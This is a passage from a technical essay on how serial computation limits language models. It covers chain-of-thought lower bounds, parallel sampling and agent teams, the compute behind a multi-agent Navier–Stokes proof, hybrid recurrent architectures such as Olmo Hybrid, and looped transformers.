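In a graph made of two separate paths, each with L points, with the labels shuffled, walking along the path from s settles the question in L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, any algorithm is right exactly half the time. That few queries must leave two neighbouring positions that the algorithm has not looked at on either path. Cutting both paths between those positions and swapping their far ends would change the answer without changing anything the algorithm has seen.

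Mirtaheri and colleagues also considered chains long enough to reach the target, using "bridge graphs" in which a short route and a long one connect each intersection to the next. The algorithm can't tell the two routes apart until it has gone some way along one. Suppose there are d intersections, the short routes take l steps and the long ones 2l, and the algorithm can query only points it has already reached. The shortest route to the target then has dl steps. A run with somewhat more than 2dl queries almost always succeeds. If the query limit is below 1.5dl by any fixed percentage, a run's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, even when the limit exceeds dl, so a vote would need exponentially many runs.

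No theorem shows that transformers have to work this way, as Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge. The route-finding construction described earlier works differently, on all pairs of points at once. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models behave like the query model.

### Long and short chains on bridge graphs

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with up to five levels, each containing a short route, a long route and a dead end. They trained some networks to write only the shortest path and others to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch and tries another if that fails. On the five-level graphs, the search-trained network was always right, while the shortest-path network produced a valid path 0.0% of the time.

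The shortest-path network did about as well as choosing at random at each intersection, which has a success rate of 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d levels, or one in 768 for five. Sampling more chains helped only as much as making more random guesses would.

At that rate, reaching 95% accuracy would take about 1,800 chains if someone could check every path. It would take about 1.6 million if the chains only voted and every chain that missed the target guessed at random. If the 768 were larger, the number of chains needed would grow in proportion to it with a checker, and in proportion to its square with a vote.

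Further training on its own verified answers also lengthened the chains of a network that had learned to write direct paths, though not always the shortest. After four rounds, its share of valid paths on three-level graphs had risen from 21% to 92%.

The same researchers tested three language models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, on 32 relabelled versions of one small bridge graph. They cut the chains off at various lengths and took votes over up to 64 of them. The models needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than chance, and voting helped only after that. But the models used many of those tokens to describe their general approach, so the threshold is weak evidence of how many dependent steps the graph requires. Once the chains were long enough, adding more chains was a more efficient use of tokens than making them longer.

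### When someone can check the answers

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and a checker can recognise a correct answer, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success. Repeated sampling works well for tasks such as programming and formal proof, provided each attempt is long enough that p isn't tiny.

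*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested parallel sampling on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62% right with one attempt, and 78% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to choose the best of eight independent attempts.

Independent attempts also did better than a sequence in which the model was shown its earlier answers and tried again. In the sequence, the model produced less reasoning on each new attempt and often repeated itself. Prompt length was not the main reason for the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code made no real difference. The result bears on what to do after the first chain ends and isn't evidence against long chains, because every independent attempt had a full-length chain of its own.

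Sharma and Chopra (2025) found the opposite in *The Sequential Edge*. At equal token budgets, refining earlier answers beat voting over independent ones in 95.6% of their configurations. The disagreement may arise partly because Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, which gives independent attempts more tokens because sequential ones are shorter. But *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that no earlier work shows off-the-shelf models producing better answers with sequential attempts than with independent ones.

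Developers can also train a model to combine parallel and sequential reasoning. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to run 16 independent threads on a programming problem, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising. The system submitted one answer per problem, which was correct as often as at least one of 16 answers from the underlying model was. It used 7.6 million tokens per problem, or about 475,000 per thread, so it still did a lot of sequential work.

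### Teams that exchange messages

Communication changes which tasks a group can speed up. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analysed teams of w agents that split an input of N items equally. For state tracking, each agent works through its share, and the team then combines the results in pairs. This takes about N/w + log w steps. A shell game with 1,024 moves takes a single agent about 1,024 steps, but 32 agents need about 37. Connectivity, which voting cannot solve, also has fast parallel algorithms, so a large enough team could in principle solve it.

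Following a chain of k facts (such as the boss of the friend of the teacher of Mary) still takes k steps in their model, up to a logarithmic factor, because each answer determines which fact to look up next, and another agent may hold that fact. This limit depends partly on the model's restriction that an agent can receive only one token per step. Circuits don't have that restriction and can follow pointers in about log n rounds.

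Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a speedup requires communication. If a task needs only a constant number of messages no matter how many agents share it, one agent could solve it with a chain of thought of constant length. A team also can't reduce the total number of tokens by more than a constant factor.

### Controlled studies of agent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, single agents scored 0.35 on average and teams with a coordinator scored 0.63. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in Minecraft step by step, single agents scored 0.57 and teams scored between 0.17 and 0.35, depending on their structure. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams scored almost the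 same as single agents.

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast by how easily each task divides into independent parts. This is plausible, but their task complexity scores for the two benchmarks are nearly identical (0.41 and 0.42), so the explanation relies on reading the transcripts. In one PlanCraft example, a single agent finished in three moves, while a team split the job into unnecessary subtasks. The losses on PlanCraft seem to come more from wasting a fixed budget on coordination than from a long chain of dependent steps.

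Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, controlled the dependencies directly. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks, and varied how many subtasks depended on others. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a standard formula from parallel computing. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on s agents and the rest must happen in sequence, the greatest possible speedup is

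S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For five agents, this gives 3.6 when p is 0.9, 1.7 when p is 0.5, and 1.2 when p is 0.2. With unlimited agents, the figure for p = 0.2 rises only to 1.25.

The speedups came in the order the formula predicts, and the most serial tasks gained almost nothing. Coordination reduced the speedups further. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup across all tasks was 1.36. When the agents chose their own, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. On the serial tasks, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens on average, with a speedup of 1.13.

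Running several teams of agents on the same task can save time even when each team works sequentially. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that launches three teams and stops when the first one finishes. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, this was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one team, at 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost. The system avoids waiting for an unusually slow team, but the fastest team still has to go through all its steps.

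### The Navier–Stokes proof as a worked example

For language models, it is convenient to measure the serial part of a task in tokens. Let D be the number of tokens in the longest sequence where each depends on the one before. However many agents work on the task, it takes at least

D × (seconds per token).

This is the minimum wall-clock time. D can be much smaller than the number of tokens in a chain of thought, because a model may spend much of its chain on alternatives that other agents could have explored in parallel.

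In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one agent could write about 32 million tokens in that time, and 10,000 agents could write about 300 billion.

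OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent, which averages 41 tokens per second for each agent. The agents probably wrote faster while generating text, since some joined partway through and they also had to run code and read sources.

The 32 million figure is an upper limit on D, because a line of reasoning can pass from one agent to another but still grows by only one token at a time. The 130 billion total limits how much work the team could do, and it largely determines the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put that cost in the "millions of dollars". One agent writing 100 tokens per second would take about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. At that speed, any single dependent sequence can have contained at most 0.024% of the team's tokens.

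The problem may still have required deep computation. A sequence of 32 million tokens would be far deeper than the constant-length chains in the theorem about voting. The agents also did much more than vote. They sent 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to others. It also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, the Euler equations, that nearly 100 agents had found earlier in about 50 hours. Agents could therefore build on long sequences of earlier work by others.

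The theory also doesn't apply directly to a single theorem, because circuit depth, like a task's ceiling, is defined for families of problems that grow in size.

Repeating the effort with ten times as many agents and a tenth of the time would test whether more agents can replace some of the sequential reasoning. If the larger team still found a proof, about 3 million dependent tokens would be enough, assuming 100 tokens per second. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

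### Faster chips or more chips

More chips let more agents run at once, while faster chips reduce the time per token for every agent. The table shows how long a project would take if it had 130 billion tokens of work that the agents could divide evenly, plus a sequence of dependent tokens that had to be generated in order. It ignores coordination overhead.

| System | 100,000 dependent tokens | 10 million dependent tokens |
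|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents at 100 tokens per second | 36 hours | 64 hours |
| 100,000 agents at 100 tokens per second | 3.9 hours | 31 hours |
| 10,000 agents at 1,000 tokens per second | 3.6 hours | 6.4 hours |

Ten times as many agents are almost as good as ten times the speed when the sequence of dependent steps is short. When it is long, the extra agents only halve the time, and no number of them could bring it below 28 hours.

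Operators can often trade speed per agent for total output on the same hardware. A chip that generates text for many agents at once produces more tokens in total, but each agent usually gets its tokens more slowly. Accepting the lower speed makes sense for a broad search whose answers are easy to check. Paying more per token for faster generation can be worthwhile when a sequence of dependent steps determines the finishing time.

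## Where recurrent layers pay off

Adding recurrent layers to a model can increase the serial computation within a single forward pass, whereas chains of thought and teams of agents add serial computation between passes. A recurrent layer reads the input in order and updates a fixed-size memory, called its state, at each token. It makes 1,000 successive updates on a 1,000-token input, while an attention layer does one round of computation. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer.

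The most detailed comparison of hybrids with transformers comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about what hybrids can compute, then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to compare with Ai2's transformer Olmo 3. The hybrid learned more from the same amount of text, but better state tracking probably doesn't explain why.

### A memory with linear updates

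Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, pass their state through a nonlinear function at every step, so training must process a text one token at a time. In a linear RNN, the new state is a linear function of the old one. Two successive linear updates combine into one, so training can process a whole text in parallel by combining neighbouring updates and then combining the results, much as the pairwise method does for permutations.

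Olmo Hybrid uses a type of linear RNN called Gated DeltaNet (GDN). Its state is a matrix S that works like a lookup table, with vectors of length one, called keys, as the addresses. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v, a query q, and two numbers α and β between 0 and 1. It then updates the table and reads from it:

S_new = α S_old (I − 2β kkᵀ) + vkᵀ

output = S_new q

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes nothing. The original GDN has β where this formula has 2β. In the original, a β of 1 erases the table's entry at address k, and the last term writes v there. An α below 1 makes all older entries fade.

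Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed doubling β, which allows the layer to swap two stored values. Suppose one row of the table is (x, y), k = (1, −1)/√2, α and β are both 1, and the layer writes nothing new.

| Version | Rows of the update matrix | What happens to (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, I − kkᵀ | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | Both entries become (x + y)/2 |
| Doubled, I − 2kkᵀ | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | The row becomes (y, x) |

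The original version averages the two values, and no later step can recover which was which. Both versions preserve the sum x + y, but the original multiplies the difference x − y by 0, while the doubled version multiplies it by −1. With β between 0 and 1, the original can shrink the difference but can't reverse its sign, which a swap requires. The multipliers are eigenvalues of the matrix, so the change is called "negative eigenvalues".

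To follow the five-cup shell game, the layer stores five values. For each swap, it uses a key with 1/√2 and −1/√2 at the two swapped positions and zeros elsewhere. One layer can follow a game of any length this way, which no transformer of fixed depth can do if TC0 and NC1 differ.

The swaps in a trained network are slightly imperfect because α and β stay below 1. If β were 0.99, each swap would multiply the difference by −0.98, and only 13% of it would remain after 100 swaps. To track long sequences, a network needs β to be very close to 1.

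### Diagonal updates and limited memory

The first widely used linear RNNs, S4 and Mamba, could not track permutations even in principle. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, without mixing them. The final state consists of sums and products of ordinary numbers, which circuits with majority gates can compute in constant depth. S4 applies the same update matrix at every token, which these circuits can also compute. Merrill and colleagues summarise an earlier proof that both designs stay inside TC0. Adding attention layers doesn't change this, since those are in TC0 too. A linear RNN can leave TC0 only if its updates mix the entries of its state and depend on the token.

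Every recurrent layer also has a problem with recall. Suppose the input is a list of n bits followed by a request for one of them. Because the request comes after the list, the layer's state at the end of the list has to distinguish all 2ⁿ possible lists. A state of about log n bits cannot do that, by the same pigeonhole argument as in the BAPO proofs. This limit does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

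In Olmo Hybrid, the state of each GDN layer holds about 550,000 numbers, divided among 30 heads that each store a 96 by 192 table. That takes 1 megabyte, compared with 512 megabytes for a standard attention layer that stores 32,000 tokens. A head whose keys have 96 entries can keep at most 96 values perfectly separate, because at most 96 such keys can be at right angles to one another. If it stores more, the values interfere.

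### State-based recall

Attention is good at recall and weak at state tracking, and GDN is the reverse. A hybrid can obviously do whichever of the two a task requires. Merrill and colleagues proved that it can also solve a task that requires both at once, which neither kind of layer can solve alone. They call the task state-based recall, and a short program illustrates it:

```
bits = [0, 1, 0, 0, ...]
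a, b, c, d, e = 36, 23, 12, 2, 56
a, c = c, a
c, e = e, c
a, c = c, a
assert bits[a] ==
```

The model has to supply the missing bit. The first swap sets `a` to 12 and `c` to 36. The second sets `c` to 56, and the third moves that value to `a`, so the answer is the bit at index 56. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, the answer would be the bit at index 36.

A hybrid can use GDN layers to apply the swaps to the five indices and then use attention to fetch the bit at the final index, or it can fetch the bits at all five indices first and then apply the swaps to the bits. Either order needs only one switch between layer types. Whether more switches would make hybrids more expressive is an open question.

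A transformer fails on long enough programs if TC0 and NC1 differ. When the list contains a single 1 and the query is about variable a, solving the task reveals whether the index of that 1 ended up in a, which is equivalent to following one cup in the shell game. A recurrent network fails because the list comes before the swaps, so it has to store the whole list before it can work out the index. If the swaps came first, it could work out the index and then pick out that bit when it arrived.

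Merrill and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a hybrid of fixed depth can solve every problem in NC1 if it has polynomially many padding tokens. The proof relies on Barrington's result that permutations of five objects can encode any such problem. Attention layers write the permutations into the padding tokens, and a GDN layer composes them. A padded hybrid can therefore evaluate any formula built from AND and OR, which padded transformers cannot do if the conjecture holds, and padded recurrent networks cannot do at all. However, the hybrid needs a lot of padding. A balanced formula with 1,024 inputs has a depth of 10, and Barrington's construction turns it into about 4¹⁰, or a million, permutations.

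Fixed-depth hybrids are also limited to a class called PNC1, which lies between NC1 and L. Of the variable-tracing programs considered earlier, they can handle swaps among five variables at any length. If PNC1 is smaller than L, they can handle neither long chains of copying between an unlimited number of variables nor programs that build logic circuits.

### A task on which recurrent layers hardly help

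*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), however, proves that on one task, adding recurrent layers cannot make up for having too few full-attention layers. The task gives the model L functions, each written out as a table, and asks for the result of applying them one after another. The prompt lists the functions in reverse, so a recurrent layer reads the last one first. A model with L + 1 full-attention layers can solve the task, but a hybrid with L − 1 cannot, even with a vast number of recurrent layers between them. For two functions, three full-attention layers are enough, while one followed by 4,096 recurrent layers is not.

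The two results are compatible. Recurrent layers help when a small state changes many times, but they contribute little to looking up one fact after another in a long text. Ye and colleagues caution that the practical implications need testing. Their bound is also far too weak to apply to real inputs. For two functions, it holds only when the model's width times its precision is at most n^(1/1024), where n is the input length in tokens. At Olmo Hybrid's width and 16-bit precision, the input would have to exceed 10^4,900 tokens.

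### Small networks trained on each task

Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer networks on programs like the one above. The hybrid had three GDN layers followed by one attention layer. They also trained versions without negative eigenvalues. The table gives the accuracy of the best run of each type at the hardest setting, which for the two tasks with swaps was twice the longest training length.

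| Network | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 128 bits | State-based recall, 128 swaps and bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Linear RNN | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Linear RNN, no negative eigenvalues | 22% | 67% | 57% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| Guessing | about 20% | 50% | 50% |

This is the pattern the theorems predict. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid still recalled perfectly but lost its advantage on both tasks that involve swaps, though only when inputs were long. With 64 updates, it still tracked the state correctly 96% of the time.

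The transformer did worse than the limits on its expressivity would force it to. It got 51% of programs with four updates right, and 28% of those with eight. The four-layer transformers of He and colleagues handled about 30 permutations, so training caused the failure at short lengths. The test is better evidence that hybrids learn state tracking easily than that transformers cannot represent it at these lengths.

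### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with GDN layers and keeps full attention in the other quarter. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters and train at about the same speed, so using fewer training tokens also means using less computation.

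During pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
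| Mathematics, after mid-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

The hybrid was behind on code after pretraining, although code is an obvious place to expect a benefit from state-based recall. It caught up only in mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the code benchmarks mostly involve writing short programs, which seldom requires tracking dozens of swaps.

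RULER tests retrieval from long texts. The rise from 70.9 for Olmo 3 to 85.0 for the released Olmo Hybrid overstates the effect of the architecture, because the two models were also adapted to long inputs in different ways. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which rescales the model's position encodings, while the released Olmo Hybrid used DroPE, which removes them. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (Ai2, 2026) reports that the hybrid scored 76.9 with YaRN, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. DroPE added the other 8, perhaps because recurrent layers already carry information about order.

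Olmo Hybrid also used an improved data mix from a larger Olmo 3 model and a different learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training with the older mix but did not complete a run with it. The 49% figure therefore measures the combined effect of the architecture and these training changes.

### What the scaling laws add

A separate set of smaller models avoids this problem, because only the architecture differed. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure GDN models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each at five amounts of data. They then fitted the standard formula

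loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (This α and β have nothing to do with those in the GDN update.) E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B, the data coefficient, sets how much loss is due to limited data, and β sets how fast that part shrinks as the data grows.

When all five parameters of the scaling law were fitted freely, both the exponents and the coefficients of the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. Fixing both exponents at 0.22 narrowed the confidence intervals enough that those for the data coefficient, 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, did not overlap. If everything else were equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss.

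The same fit, however, gave the hybrid a slightly higher E. With the fitted values for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss between 2.15 and 2.16 for both architectures. The actual losses were 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3, so the fit with fixed exponents seems to understate the hybrid's advantage at large scale. A lower B is still weak grounds for a forecast that doesn't also take E into account.

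The projected savings come from the free fit. To reach the same loss as a transformer, the hybrid is projected to need 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times fewer at 7 billion and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. But the 95% interval at 70 billion runs from 0.7 to 5.8, so the hybrid could need more data than the transformer. The interval rules out zero savings at only one of the six projected sizes, 3 billion. Ai2 acknowledges that the coefficient differences in the free fit are inconclusive.

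### Why expressivity might lower the coefficient

Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for why the ability to track permutations would help a model predict ordinary text, based on an existing theory of scaling called the quantization model. This theory treats language modelling as a huge number of separate small tasks, each either learned or not. The tasks differ greatly in frequency, and the k-th most common one is relevant to a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(s+1)), for some constant s above zero.

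Suppose a model learns a task after seeing T relevant examples. With D tokens of training data, it will have learned the most common tasks, down to a rank of about (D/T)^(1/(s+1)). The remaining loss comes from the rarer tasks, whose total share of the text is proportional to

(D/T)^(−s/(s+1)).

The exponent s/(s+1) depends only on how the tasks are distributed in the text, and the number of examples, T, affects only the coefficient.

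Suppose the architecture cannot express some fraction of the tasks. It can still approximate them by memorising common cases, but that takes more examples than learning a compact rule. A more expressive architecture has to memorise fewer tasks, so it needs fewer examples per task on average. This lowers the coefficient without changing the exponent, as in the fitted scaling laws.

The size of the effect is also plausible. The observed difference in B would follow if the transformer could not express about 8% of the tasks, the hybrid could express them all, and an inexpressible task needed 100 times as many examples as an expressible one. But nobody has measured either number, and many other pairs of values would fit equally well.

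The results on depth weaken this explanation. A transformer with 32 layers can track state for at least 64 symbols, and probably for many more, so few sentences contain a state-tracking problem that it cannot solve. The explanation therefore has to rely on the looser claim that hybrids represent such tasks more compactly even at short lengths. The prediction is also not specific to expressivity, because any change that let a model learn from fewer examples would lower the coefficient in the same way. Merrill and colleagues warn against taking their model's quantitative predictions too seriously.

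### Does state tracking cause the gain?

Removing negative eigenvalues directly tests whether the ability to track long sequences of swaps explains the gain on ordinary text. On the synthetic tasks, removing them destroyed that ability in the hybrid. If the ability explained the gain, the language models should also have become worse. The table gives their average score in bits per byte, where lower is better, on a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tasks.

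| Architecture | Tracks permutations at any length? | 760M scale | 1B scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| GDN hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | Unknown | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| GDN hybrid | Yes | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The two GDN hybrids performed almost equally well. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, though they add that GDN without negative eigenvalues might still solve some other NC1-complete problems. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the Mamba-2 hybrid, which stays within TC0, beat the transformer at six of the seven sizes, all but the largest. GDN beat Mamba-2 at every size, which fits the theory, but the two differ in more than expressivity.

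Several other explanations are possible. GDN can overwrite a single entry in its memory, while Mamba-2 can only let its entries fade, and overwriting may help with ordinary text whether or not the task involves tracking permutations. Olmo Hybrid also trained more stably than Olmo 3. Sudden spikes in the size of the weight updates became more frequent during Olmo 3's training, but not during Olmo Hybrid's. At 7 billion parameters, the recurrent layers replaced layers that could see only 4,096 tokens, so they gave the model another way to use information from further back.

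In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the source of the gain by comparing the probability that Olmo 3 (a transformer) and Olmo Hybrid each gave to the actual next token in the same texts. On average, the hybrid gave about 3.9% more probability than the transformer to content words, such as nouns and verbs (0.0384 nats), and about 2.4% more to function words, such as "of" and "the" (0.0238 nats).

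The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared where the model could copy from earlier text. When a token completed a five-token sequence that had already occurred, the gap was less than a tenth of its overall average. The advantage was also larger on opening brackets than on closing brackets in prose, code and markup. A closing bracket depends on an opening one that attention can find directly.

Li and Merrill then wrote short test passages. In one test, the passage described two people with different attributes, and the model later had to identify which person had one of them. The hybrid did better, and at some distances between the description and the question, the transformer did worse than guessing. In another test, the model had to close a bracket or tag opened as many as 1,024 tokens earlier, and the transformer did better at every distance.

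These patterns suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what a document is about, but they are not evidence that the layers help with state tracking in the theorists' sense. In the "entity tracking" test, nobody's attributes change, so the model only has to look up a fact from earlier in the text. Attention can do this in principle, and theorists count it among attention's strengths, so the transformer's poor result needs another explanation.

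Only about a quarter of the difference between content and function words remained after Li and Merrill controlled for word frequency, difficulty, repetition and similar factors. Those factors and the type of word together explained about 0.2% of the variation in the gap from token to token. All three natural-text patterns also appeared when they compared an NVIDIA transformer with an NVIDIA hybrid that uses Mamba-2 layers. That hybrid is within TC0, so the patterns don't require the ability to track permutations over sequences of arbitrary length.

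On this evidence, hybrids have two separate advantages. Negative eigenvalues let them follow long sequences of ordered updates, which the synthetic tests confirm. They also learn ordinary text from less data, mostly for some other reason. A forecaster should therefore not treat better training efficiency as a sign that a hybrid will be good at state tracking. To test whether the two are related, researchers could train large hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues and compare them on code or text that contains long sequences of updates.

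### After post-training

Ai2 also gave Olmo Hybrid most of the post-training that turned Olmo 3 into an assistant. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but lower on the 2024 AIME (66.2 to 69.6). After the last stage, which trained the models to answer without a long chain of thought, the hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME and Olmo 3 scored 23.5.

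Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, by the researcher who led this work, suggests that the training data may have suited the hybrid less well. Stronger models wrote much of that data, and a model with a different architecture may learn best from different teachers. Numerical errors were another problem, because a recurrent layer rounds its state at every token and the errors can build up over a long answer. Scores fell sharply unless the researchers used slower settings or stored the state at higher precision.

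Expressivity theory suggests that a hybrid could write a shorter chain of thought on tasks with many ordered updates, because it can do more of the updates within each forward pass. Comparing chain lengths on the shell game as the number of swaps grows would test this. The theory doesn't predict that hybrids should be worse at long reasoning.

Hybrids should also need less compute for long chains, because a recurrent layer does the same amount of computation for each new token however long the context is. In the earlier 32-layer example, keeping full attention in only eight layers would raise the length at which attention uses as much compute as everything else from about 61,000 tokens to about 244,000. A chain of 850,000 tokens would take about 30% as much compute as it would with full attention in every layer. Transformers that use sliding windows can also get part of this saving.

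Software support for recurrent layers was still immature in early 2026. Interconnects reported that the slower settings cancelled out the expected savings in reinforcement learning, and estimated that the tools would need another three to six months to mature.

### Hybrids in released models

Several developers had released hybrids by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 used forms of GDN, as did Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 used Mamba layers. According to Merrill and colleagues, the three GDN-based hybrids all leave out negative eigenvalues.

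Developers who judge architectures by ordinary benchmarks have good reason to leave out negative eigenvalues, which make no visible difference there. But the theorem about state-based recall does not cover the hybrids that lack them. The Mamba hybrids remain within TC0, so the usual forecast about tracking permutations still applies. There is no firm theoretical answer for the GDN hybrids without negative eigenvalues, but results from small networks suggest that they should do well on moderately long sequences and fail on longer ones.

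Developers of the leading closed models do not usually publish their architectures. Interconnects estimates about an even chance that at least one of the three leading closed models uses recurrent layers, and calls this a total guess. Forecasts that apply the TC0 limit to those models therefore depend on an assumption about their layers as well as on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

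## Repeating layers instead of writing tokens

A recurrent layer adds serial steps as it moves along the text. A network can also add serial steps by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. This is one of four designs that give a model more computation without making it write more tokens.

| Design | What goes in | What repeats | Does serial depth grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
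| Looped layers | The vectors at every position | A block of layers, over the whole text | Yes, with the number of loops |
| Hidden-state feedback | The final vector at the last position, in place of a written token | The whole network, for one new position at a time | Yes, with the number of steps |
| Pause or padding tokens | Blank tokens after the prompt | Nothing | No |
| Diffusion | A noisy draft of the output | The whole network, over the draft | Hardly, if the output has a fixed size |

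Researchers use the term "latent reasoning" for both looping and hidden-state feedback, because the intermediate results stay in the network's vectors. Looped models often run a few layers at the bottom and top once and repeat only the block between them. Coconut, which Meta published in 2024, uses hidden-state feedback.

### Why a loop can be worth more than a token

Combining n updates in pairs takes about log n rounds, and a looped transformer can carry out every round with the same weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that logarithmically many loops therefore let a transformer recognize every regular language and solve graph connectivity at any input length. A transformer that instead writes logarithmically many tokens stays inside TC0, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, it cannot recognize every regular language, and it cannot solve graph connectivity.

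*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) extends the comparison to longer runs. TC^k is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve in depth proportional to (log n)^k. Transformers with (log n)^k loops, or (log n)^k steps of hidden-state feedback, can solve exactly the problems in TC^k. Transformers that write (log n)^k tokens can solve only problems in TC^(k−1).

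The difference arises because a token carries so little information that, for an input of n symbols, a shallow circuit can check every possible chain of log n tokens at once. Xu and Sato split a longer chain into blocks of log n tokens and replace each block with such a circuit, so the total depth grows with the number of blocks. For an input of about a million symbols, a chain of 400 tokens becomes 20 blocks of 20. This method doesn't work when layers are repeated, because a hidden vector has far too many possible values to check.

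The circuit in this proof would be impractically large, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a block of 20 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible values. That is still polynomial, at roughly n¹⁷, but no real network could check them all. In an actual model, 20 written tokens may well provide 20 serial steps.

In the results on latent reasoning, the width of the vectors can also grow polynomially with n, and the weights can differ for each input length. With enough width, one loop can compute all the intermediate results at a given depth together. The extra width matters most for hidden-state feedback, because each step adds only one vector to hold the results, whereas a loop updates the vectors at every position.

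Xu and Sato trained small networks to compare loops with written steps. The table shows their accuracy on two tasks.

| Computation allowed | Composing 64 permutations | Connectivity, size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| 4 loops | 0.8% | 95.8% |
| 6 loops | 100% | 99.0% |
| 8 loops | 100% | 99.0% |
| 8 written steps | 0.8% | 81.0% |
| 16 written steps | 0.8% | 81.4% |
| 32 written steps | 100% | 88.2% |
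| 64 written steps | 100% | 100% |

Combining 64 permutations in pairs would take exactly six loops, since 2⁶ = 64. Four loops would cover only 16, and the network did no better than guessing with four. On connectivity and arithmetic, the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically with problem size. On edit distance (the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another), eight loops reached 90.7% accuracy and 64 written steps reached 94.8%, though the two methods may not have been tested on strings of the same length.

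A looped network can take fewer steps and still do more arithmetic. If both methods use a block of the same size, six loops over 64 positions apply it 384 times, while reading 64 tokens and writing 32 applies it 96 times. Xu and Sato argue that a loop takes about as long as writing a token, because chips are more efficient when they process many positions at once. On that assumption, the looped network would do four times as much arithmetic but finish several times sooner.

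When the number of steps can grow polynomially, this advantage is only in speed. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) cites a proof that T loops can simulate T written steps, so both methods can solve every problem in P.

### When written steps have the advantage

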